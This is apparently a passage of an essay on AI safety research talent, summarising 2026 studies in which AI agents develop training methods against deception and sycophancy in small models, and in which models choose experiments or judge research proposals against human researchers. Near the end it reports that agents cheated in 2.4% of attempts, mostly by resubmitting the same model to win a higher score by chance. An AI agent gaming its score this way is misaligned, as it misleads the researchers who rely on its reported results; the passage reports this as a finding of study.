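Transformer relies on interviews and examples. Nobody it quotes counted how often safety researchers repeat old work, or how many of their claims fail when outsiders check them, so it is hard to know how large the problem is. Recruiting academics would help only if they remained free to criticise. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. A professor who depends on that money may hesitate to call a popular line of research misguided.

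### What AI agents can and cannot yet do

AI agents can now do some of the work that recruiters once needed people for. This is new evidence about which skills are scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten measurable problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

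Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then try again, for up to 48 hours. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method for each of the ten problems improved the model on that one too.

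They then asked 28 experienced safety researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in the field, for ideas on the same problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

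Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make so many attempts cheaply is a real advantage. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers they trained models on, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

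In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that AI could also be good at choosing experiments. They gave people and AI models eight research problems, and a separate AI coder ran the experiments each participant requested. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts. These problems were also fixed in advance and gave quick feedback, the conditions under which Yudkowsky expected accomplished outsiders to look most impressive.

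AI did much worse at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models did about as well as guessing. One reason was that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that.

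Safety researchers' judgement may still be unreliable. Baig and colleagues found that before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After discussion, agreement reached 68% among judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about. The 77% applies only to pairs where that researcher had also given the two proposals clearly different scores. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

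It is surprising that the ten raters agreed so little, because they came from MATS and Constellation, a safety research centre, and probably shared many of the assumptions that Ben thought were essential. Yudkowsky could take the 53% as a sign that the field can't recognise good work. But an AI system wrote all the proposals, and if most were about equally good, even excellent judges would often disagree about them. The raters were also fairly junior, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety.

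If agents keep getting better at well-defined problems, recruiters will need fewer people who can implement a known method and more who can decide what to work on or design tests that agents can't cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

It is unclear which group is better at choosing problems. Leike thought people learned much of this judgement during a PhD, while Ben thought it came from understanding the community's ideas. TASTE can't show which group is better, because all of its raters were already safety researchers. It would be useful to show the same proposals to established ML researchers who had never worked on safety. If they and the safety researchers preferred different proposals, a funder could pay for some of each group's favourites and compare the results, but would need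 to decide in advance who would judge them.
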